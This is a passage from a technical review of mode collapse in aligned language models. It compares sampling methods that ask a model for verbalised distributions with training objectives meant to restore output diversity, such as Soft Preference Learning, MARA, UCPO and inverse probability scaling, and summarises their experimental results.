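Longer lists were more accurate. With one item per list, GPT-4o's distance from four of the targets was 0.30 to 0.60, as bad as ordinary sampling. With five items it was at most 0.20, and with 20 items at most 0.08. For five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lists of 20 had a distance of at most 0.05 in all 25 tests. When the same models gave one answer per call, the distance was above 0.20 in 21 of the 25.

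The items in a list are not independent draws, however. GPT-4o put them in almost the same order every time, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 between lists. Its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, while for one of the uneven targets it grouped identical answers together. Always using the first item therefore gives nearly the same answer each time, so it is better to pick a position at random. Shuffling the list also removes the artificial order, but it doesn't make the proportions vary between lists as they would in random samples.

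Jang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B also bear on whether listing recovers the base distribution.

| Llama 3.1 8B | One answer per call | List of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The tuned model's lists match the targets much more accurately than the base model's single answers do. Their distances from the targets imply that the two distributions differ by at least 0.13 on average, so the lists don't recover the base model's distribution. The base model's lists are also more accurate than its single answers. Listing seems to make it easier to match a stated distribution even before alignment, so its advantage can't come only from undoing sharpening.

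### Opinion surveys

In their survey experiments, Jang and colleagues left the target out of the prompt. On 100 questions from Pew surveys, they compared the answers GPT-4o gave as 100 simulated people with the percentages it gave when asked in a single request how much of the public would give each answer.

The simulated people's answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 for the single request. Zhang and colleagues' prompt scored 0.23, not significantly different from the single request. Matching the simulated people to the respondents on age, income, party and other traits did not help. The single request was closer even on the 25 questions where its estimates were worst, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49 for the simulated people.

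This is good evidence that a model can state facts about public opinion that its individual answers don't reflect, but poor evidence that the stated percentages come from the base distribution. Pew publishes its results, so a model may have been trained on reports of these or similar surveys. If simulated answers were just a sharpened version of the distribution the model states, both methods should do badly on many of the same questions, but Jang and colleagues found essentially no correlation between their errors (0.008).

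For someone estimating public opinion, the source of the numbers matters less than their accuracy. But accuracy is hard to check for a population nobody has surveyed, and a single estimate doesn't provide an answer for each simulated person. When a simulation needs individual answers, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the prompt for each simulated person, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 on these 100 questions.

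### Games and personality tests with newer models

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with newer models in *BehaviorBench*. Their nine tasks cover choices in economic games, answers to a personality questionnaire, personality scores and ages. For each task, they had the model predict many individuals and pooled the predictions, and separately asked it once for the distribution across the whole population. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the human data for two of the tasks, with game choices on a scale from 0 to 100.

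| Model | Games, individual | Games, stated | Personality, individual | Personality, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 4.96 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 6.84 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 4.38 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 12.2 | 5.14 | 9.73 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 3.23 | 5.24 |

The three large general-purpose models are far more accurate when they state the distribution, but their individual predictions are still too narrow. Across the nine tasks, the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's predictions is 53% of the human standard deviation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 70%.

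Centaur-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, shows the opposite pattern. Its individual predictions have 93% of the human spread, but its stated distributions are worse than its pooled predictions on all nine tasks. Training on individual choices may have taught it to imitate people while weakening its ability to answer questions about them. Its score of 38% on an economics contest, where the best models scored 96%, fits this explanation.

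Even the strongest models don't always do better by stating a distribution. Claude Opus 5 was less accurate when it stated a distribution than when it made individual predictions for ages (5.90 compared with 3.70) and for a missing questionnaire answer (0.39 compared with 0.34). In both tasks, the individual predictions drew on information about each real person, such as their other 49 questionnaire answers, which a single question about the whole population leaves out.

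### Quality, weaker models and cost

The verbalised prompt lowers quality only slightly on average. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the AI judge's average score fell from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. Asking for a plain list gave almost the same scores, so the loss seems to come from writing several responses at once. Longer lists increased diversity further but lowered quality.

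Some models lost much more. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's score fell from 48.7 to 41.5 for poems and from 84.3 to 76.4 for jokes. The multi-turn version often did better on poems, raising the average score to 66.4, but it lowered Llama's joke score further, to 73.0.

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models benefit more from the method. Their evidence is from poems, where the basic prompt raised diversity by an average of 9.6 points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 6.4 points for their smaller counterparts. But that difference comes entirely from Gemini, since GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 points and GPT-4.1 mini gained 6.4. On stories and jokes, the smaller model in each pair gained slightly more. Only the reasoning variant on poems shows a clear advantage for both larger models.

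Small models have trouble with the format. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gave a usable distribution for only 82 of the 100 questions. Its average distance on those 82 was 0.24, compared with 0.53 for simulated people across all 100. The method can therefore be worth using with a small model if a program checks the output.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a distribution had little overall effect on factual accuracy or refusals. On 300 factual questions, the response with the highest stated probability was correct 33% of the time, compared with 31% for direct requests. Qwen3-235B was an exception, with at least one of its five answers correct on 50% of questions, down from 60%. Across 353 harmful prompts and six models, the refusal rate fell from 98.2% to 97.5%.

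The extra variety can also make synthetic training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, then fine-tuned three small models on the questions, paired with worked answers from another model. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct requests, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists, 36.1% with verbalised distributions and 37.5% with the multi-turn version. As in the creative writing tests, most of the gain over direct requests came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added a smaller amount.

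Whether the method takes extra computation depends on how many responses someone needs. Thirty poems take roughly the same amount of text whether the model writes them one at a time or in lists of five. Someone who wants a single reply has to wait for five and discard four, which is wasteful in an ordinary chat, especially if the replies are long. For survey estimates, the method takes much less computation because one request replaces 100 simulated respondents. People can also change the sampling settings while using it. In Zhang and colleagues' poem tests, combining the method with a higher temperature gave a better balance of diversity and quality than either a direct request or a plain list.

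## Changing what training rewards

Sampling methods can only work with what the aligned model still produces, so a sampler may have to generate thousands of stories to find one about a spaceship. Developers can avoid this by changing the training objective so that spaceship stories don't become so rare. Generating varied answers then takes no more compute than generating repetitive ones, but people who only have access to a finished closed model can't use this approach.

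### Subtracting the typicality bias

If the raters' bias adds α · log π_b(y) to the reward, the obvious fix is to subtract it before training. Developers don't know α, so they have to use an estimate, a. The corrected reward is

r(y) − a · log π_b(y) = r_true(y) + (α − a) · log π_b(y)

and the optimum for that reward is

π_a(y) ∝ π_b(y)^(1 + (α − a)/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

With a perfect estimate, the exponent is 1 and the result is the unbiased distribution, which keeps the full preference for quality. But any error in the estimate is divided by β, which is small, and this magnifies the error. The table shows the effect on the three equally good coffee jokes at β = 0.05.

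| Error in a | Exponent | Mugged coffee | Espresso | Cold brew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too low | 2 | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| None | 1 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.05 too high | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.10 too high | −1 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 54.5% |

At an exponent of 0, the base model's probabilities have no effect, and the model makes all tied responses equally likely. This is harmless for three jokes but could be a problem for longer text. If there are ten short ways to make a point and 10,000 long-winded ones, all equally good, the model would be long-winded 99.9% of the time. Below 0, the model gives the highest probability to the tied responses that are least likely under the base model.

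Small errors also matter more for long responses. An error of 0.005 changes the exponent by only 0.1, but that changes the odds between two tied responses by a factor of about 900 if they are 68 nats apart under the base model.

The HelpSteer estimate of α has a standard error of 0.07, which at β = 0.05 would move the exponent by 1.4 in either direction. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted that estimate to the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the correction should also use the average, and the same error would then change the exponent for 100-token responses by only 0.014. Subtracting 0.57 times the total when raters respond to the average would cause a far larger error, giving an exponent of about −10 for 100-token responses.

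Subtracting all of α also removes any preference for typical answers that really are clearer, which is worth keeping.

Another option is to edit the reward model itself, but the style preferences that Fein and colleagues studied were hard to remove this way.

### Giving entropy its own weight

The KL penalty combines two terms:

−KL(π ‖ π_b) = H(π) + E[log π_b(y)]

Here H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses. The second term is higher when those responses are more likely under the base model. Ordinary training gives both terms the same weight, β.

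Slocum and colleagues propose giving them different weights, a method they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL). With an *entropy weight* of η, the objective is

E[r(y)] + η · H(π) + β · E[log π_b(y)]

The proof for the ordinary objective still works if f(y) is now π_b(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η). With a typicality bias in the reward, the optimum is

π_a(y) ∝ π_b(y)^((α + β)/η) · exp(r_true(y)/η)

Setting η = α + β makes the exponent 1, which gives exactly the inverted distribution. In theory, SPL could therefore produce this distribution, which token temperature can't, but it would also favour quality less strongly, as inversion does.

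SPL is less sensitive than reward correction to errors in α. Suppose β is 0.05 and α is 0.2, so γ is 5. If a developer underestimates α by 0.05, the exponent is 1.25 with SPL and 2 with reward correction. If the developer overestimates α by the same amount, the exponent is 0.83 with SPL and 0 with reward correction.

Like DPO, SPL doesn't need a separate reward model. Solving the optimum for the reward gives r(y) = η · log π(y) − β · log π_b(y) plus a constant, which cancels when comparing two responses. If raters preferred y₁ to y₂, training therefore minimises

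−log σ(η · log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − β · log(π_b(y₁)/π_b(y₂)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Setting η = β gives ordinary DPO.

Reward correction fits into the same loss. Subtracting a · log π_b(y) from the reward is the same as keeping η = β in the first term and replacing β with β − a in the second. Anyone who can run DPO with the base model as the reference could therefore try it by changing one coefficient. If α is larger than β, the new coefficient should be negative.

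Xiao and colleagues' *preference matching* method removes the base model from the objective entirely by replacing the KL penalty with −log π(y), whose average is the entropy. This is equivalent to setting η to 1 and giving log π_b no weight, so the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)). The model then chooses between two responses in the same ratio as the raters do. If 80% of raters prefer one response, the model produces it four times as often as the other.

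If the raters have a typicality bias, preference matching reproduces it, and tied responses appear in proportion to π_b(y)^α. The table compares the methods on the earlier example, which has three good responses and one bad one (D), using α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

| Training | Entropy weight | Weight on log π_b | Exponent | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Corrected reward | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.3% |
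| SPL with η = α + β | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Preference matching | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 17.9% |

Preference matching has a serious problem with free text, because nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. Suppose that only 10³⁰ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token strings make sense, and that all sensible strings earn one reward and all the others a lower one. The two rewards would have to differ by about 161 for the model to write a sensible string even half the time, whereas a difference of 1 is enough for raters to choose the better response 73% of the time.

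Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version that considers only responses resembling natural language. Their method reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution implied by the reward model from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The models matched the reward model's preferences better, but this measure doesn't show whether they moved closer to the base distribution.

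### Soft Preference Learning in practice

Slocum and colleagues first tested SPL on chat. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF preference dataset with β = 0.1, using η/β ratios from 1 to 11, and compared it with DPO at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured diversity using embeddings, logical disagreement between responses, and variation in content. They also used three measures of quality, including a general chatbot benchmark and a separate reward model.

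SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a higher token temperature on all nine combinations of these measures. It beat every sampling method tested, including min-p and top-p at high temperatures, on six of the nine. On the other three, truncation made token temperature competitive with SPL without any retraining.

The example prompt asks for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both DPO stories are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a token temperature of 1.4, one of them breaks down into fragments of code and non-words. The two SPL stories, with η/β = 2, are about different doctors and relatives. Both are readable, though the second is muddled about who is estranged from whom.

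SPL's reference model in this experiment was already instruction-tuned, so even a perfect result would have left in place any narrowing from Mistral's earlier tuning.

In the second experiment, Slocum and colleagues took a Mistral 7B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, trained it on UltraFeedback, and sampled 128 answers to each mathematics problem. The table shows the share of hard problems that each model solved at least once.

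| Method | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 28.0% |
| DPO, T = 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| DPO, T = 1.2 | 0.6% | 21.7% | 0.4% | 21.3% |
| SPL, η/β = 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 0.8% | 29.2% |
| SPL, η/β = 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 0.9% | 31.9% |

SPL did best on both sets after 128 attempts, but at different settings. The clearest result is at 1.2, where the higher token temperature badly damaged DPO and SPL did much better. The best SPL setting beat DPO at T = 1.1 by only 4.3 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. Each set had 200 problems, only some of them hard, so these leads could reflect only a few problems. With min-p sampling, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

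On problems of medium difficulty, ordinary DPO scored higher than SPL throughout, reaching 85.3% on GSM8K after 128 attempts compared with 81.1% for the better SPL setting. This makes sense, since variety helps most when the model's most likely approach is usually wrong. A ratio of 1.1 or 1.2 would also undo very little sharpening if γ were 2 or more, so these experiments don't test a full reversal.

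SPL also improved calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO made the model more overconfident than after supervised fine-tuning. Raising η/β reversed this and eventually made the model better calibrated than before preference training, with similar accuracy. But a higher token temperature can also fix overconfidence on one-letter answers, so this result is weaker evidence for SPL than the results on longer text.

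Quality falls when η is large, as the formula predicts. Slocum and colleagues found that the best settings lay between ordinary DPO and η = 1, and suggest that noise in the preference data is one reason. Their judge rated responses at the highest temperatures as less varied in content, presumably because the text was worse. In a test on political statements, one response at η/β = 2 attributed a garbled quotation to the writer Frantz Fanon and gave a page number for it.

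Still, they report that SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. At that ratio, the optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1/11. In the earlier example with 50,000 junk tokens, that exponent would give the junk a combined weight about 8,000 times that of the one sensible token. Only an enormous difference in reward could offset this at every step.

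This is probably because training stopped far from the optimum. The loss compares pairs of responses from the dataset, and nearly all of these are readable, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to write junk. SPL may therefore work better in practice than exact whole-response flattening. For the same reason, setting η to α + β may not produce an exponent of 1 in a real training run, even if the estimate of α is perfect.

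### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that an aligned model can lose variety simply because training worked as intended. They give two reasons:

- *Small gaps in reward become huge gaps in probability.* At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the two started out equal.
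- *Equal rewards preserve unequal starting odds.* If the reference model strongly favours one of two correct answers, the optimal trained model favours it just as strongly, whatever the value of β.

The first reason is compatible with the sharpening account, because a typicality bias is one source of small reward gaps. But any other source would have the same effect, so removing the bias would not guarantee variety. An entropy bonus with a small weight would not guarantee it either. Slocum and colleagues note that the entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the one they use.

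The second reason is a different view of what training should achieve. Under the sharpening account, keeping the base model's odds between tied responses is a success, but GX-Chen and colleagues consider it a failure when those odds are very uneven, because the model will rarely produce some of the good answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. The optimum does have this property, but nobody would ever see a response with a probability of one in 10⁴³.

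Some researchers suggest reversing the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls the forward direction, KL(target ‖ π), the ideal solution because it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to outputs that are likely under the target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target by minimising either direction. If the target is narrow, a model that matches it perfectly will be narrow too.

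Using the forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), changes the optimal policy to β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A typicality bias in the reward then enters through a ratio instead of an exponential, so its effect is no longer the same as raising the reference model's probabilities to a fixed power. Responses with equal rewards still keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

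### Equal shares for all good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the condition for two responses to end up equally likely. The response that is less likely under the reference model must have a reward higher by β times the difference in log-probability. In their example, one response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while the other has 1.0 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the first becomes more likely as β increases.

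Under a typicality bias, no positive β can make tied responses equally common, because the more likely one also gets the higher reward.

Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards to create the balance. It takes all sampled responses with a reward above some threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, z, as an anchor. Every response above the threshold then gets the reward

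r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

and the rest keep their original rewards. Putting this into the usual formula cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses become equally likely.

MARA therefore produces an exponent of 0 among the good responses without estimating α. It discards the reward differences between them, including those due to typicality bias. That bias can still affect which responses reach the threshold, so an unusual joke that raters undervalue might fall below it.

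A simpler variant would give every response above the threshold the same reward, with no log-probability term. The exponent among those responses would then be 1, which recovers their base proportions. This variant also needs no estimate of α, but it ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

GX-Chen and colleagues' first language experiment suggests that the variant might not work so well in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Ordinary training should have kept the model's original odds between the two numbers. Instead, in all but one run, the model came to produce only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Unless the model almost never chose 2 at the start, training sharpened the distribution beyond the optimum. With MARA, in many runs the model learned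 to produce both numbers about equally often.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model to score the answers, and tested it on creative questions. The table compares MARA with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. Quality here is the score from a second reward model that wasn't used in training.

| Training | Quality | Distinct answers | Embedding-based diversity |
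|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. The quality scores support the claim about quality, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. Although the number of distinct answers rose, each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version is clearly ahead of RLOO, and by a small margin. Embedding-based diversity didn't improve over ordinary training.

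### Extra reward for unlikely correct answers

Most other methods of this kind come from work on mathematics and similar tasks, where a program can check each answer. Results on these tasks show whether a model can learn to spread its probability over several good answers without losing accuracy, but they don't show whether a method removes a typicality bias, because the tasks involve no human raters.

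In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) begin by measuring how an ordinary entropy bonus changes pass@8 across four tasks with different numbers of correct solutions.

| Task | Distinct correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
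| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle. In Countdown, the model must combine several numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Four tasks are not many, but the pattern makes sense because a general entropy bonus also spreads probability over wrong answers, which is only worthwhile if there are enough different right answers to find.

In its theoretical form, their alternative, *differential smoothing*, subtracts a multiple of log π_b(y) from the reward for a correct answer and adds a multiple of it for a wrong one. For correct answers, this is the same as the reward correction above. With no typicality bias to remove, the exponent is 1 − a/β, which is below 1 for any positive a, so correct answers are, by design, more evenly distributed than in the base model.

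Gai and colleagues present this as a cure for sharpening, but they also prove that the ideal objective doesn't sharpen. If the reward covers every correct answer, training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so their odds relative to each other don't change. The paper's other result, that training on a limited sample favours correct answers that were already common, better explains the lost variety.

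The actual training used the log-probability of the model from the previous update instead of the base model's, because this was more stable. The term then works much like an entropy bonus that applies only to correct answers, so the experiment does not directly test subtracting log π_b.

Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than GRPO on pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points higher on pass@64. In a comparison with the model before training, ordinary GRPO was 9.5 points better on a single attempt but 3.8 points worse after 8,192 attempts. Differential smoothing was still 1.6 points better than the original model after 8,192 attempts, so it kept at least some solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

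*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), by He, Fried and Welleck, has the same aim but adjusts rewards by rank, so that among the correct answers sampled for a problem, less likely ones get higher rewards. In a difficult setting of a toy environment with a small neural network, GRPO's pass@32 fell almost to chance, while this *unlikeliness reward* significantly improved pass@32 and increased entropy. When Gai and colleagues tested this reward on language models, it helped on some tasks but not on mathematics, and differential smoothing did better.

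A correction based on rank can't reverse a power law in general. Cancelling the exponent requires a change in reward proportional to the gap in log-probability between two answers, but a rank-based correction is the same whether one answer is twice as likely as the other or a million times as likely.

Lochab and colleagues aim directly for equal probabilities. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

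log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

where Z is the model's total probability of answering correctly, q is its distribution over the correct answers, and u gives each of them the same probability. The setting τ controls how strongly training pushes q towards u.

In each batch, UCPO divides part of the training weight among the correct answers in inverse proportion to their probabilities. If a batch contains two correct answers, one four times as likely as the other, GRPO weights them equally. With τ = 0.5, UCPO divides half the weight equally and half in inverse proportion, so the likelier answer gets 35% and the other gets 65%. The total weight on correct answers stays the same, so UCPO doesn't reduce the pressure to be correct.

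The experiments used three models, trained on competition-style problems and tested on five benchmarks. The table shows average scores, including the best pass@64 among the five other diversity methods tried.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@64, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
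| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 72.4% |

UCPO clearly improves on GRPO, although its pass@1 is about 2 points lower for the smallest model. It beats the best alternative by less than a point on each model, but that alternative differs between models, so UCPO is at least more consistent. It also had the highest share of equations that were unique among correct solutions to the same problem, at 21.5% compared with 18.2% for GRPO. An ordinary entropy bonus raised average pass@64 by only 0.2 to 2.1 points and lowered the share of unique equations.

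Equal probability for every correct response is a strange target when responses are long. Lochab and colleagues' analysis of why models collapse treats all solutions that use the same strategy as one answer, but their training weights depend on the probabilities of individual responses, which can easily differ by tens of nats just because one solution is longer. With eight correct responses and τ = 0.5, a response far less likely than the others would get 56% of the weight, even if it used the same strategy in more words. *Beyond Mode Collapse* uses a related method that compares the model's distribution over each batch with a target, but first corrects for length to avoid this kind of problem.

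### Counting outcomes

Sinha and colleagues count final outcomes instead of using the probabilities of whole responses. Their *inverse probability scaling* divides each reward by the outcome's share of the current batch. If 12 of 16 samples reach outcome A, 4 reach outcome B, and each sample has a reward of 1, then each A sample gets 1.33 and each B sample gets 4. The two outcomes then receive the same total reward, so A no longer gains just from being common.

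At the resulting equilibrium, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely, regardless of their probabilities under the base model. This method therefore also gives an exponent of 0 instead of restoring the base proportions.

The main language test was HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit the same evidence. The score is the share of valid hypotheses that the model finds.

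| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean and DNA interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains of any method here, but they depend on the settings. The score for causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of batch size and scaling cap. With only four samples per batch, the method was barely better than GRPO.

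Sinha and colleagues also report large gains in designing drug molecules, but their baseline looks unusually weak. On one task, the standard method, REINVENT, found about one high-scoring molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT with a reward function of the same name and the same score threshold, it found its first 100 high-scoring molecules in only about 1,400 evaluations. The two experiments must have differed in some important way, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the new method.

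One problem with applying inverse probability scaling to preference training is that stories and jokes seldom repeat word for word. If all 16 stories in a batch are different, each has a share of 1/16 and the method multiplies every reward by 16. This would have no effect, because GRPO rescales rewards within each batch. A developer would first have to group the stories, for example by plot, and the result would depend on what counted as the same plot.

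The second problem is that rewards fitted to human preferences have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, but it changes probabilities that are proportional to reward. If two jokes have rewards of 1 and 2, the second is twice as likely as the first. After adding 10 to both rewards, it is only 9% more likely. The method works best when the reward simply marks an outcome as right or wrong.

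### Changing the preference data

Developers can also keep the objective unchanged and choose different training examples. GX-Chen and colleagues mention Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) as a method that selects diverse data. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim.

Choosing which preference pairs to train on could in principle cancel the typicality bias exactly. Among equally good responses, the bias raises the log-odds of winning a comparison by α for each extra nat of log-probability under the base model. If the selection lowered those log-odds by the same amount, a model trained with DPO would learn a reward with no typicality term, and the exponent γ would be 1. A rule that just favours unusual responses won't necessarily match that amount, so it could leave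 part of the bias or push γ below 1.
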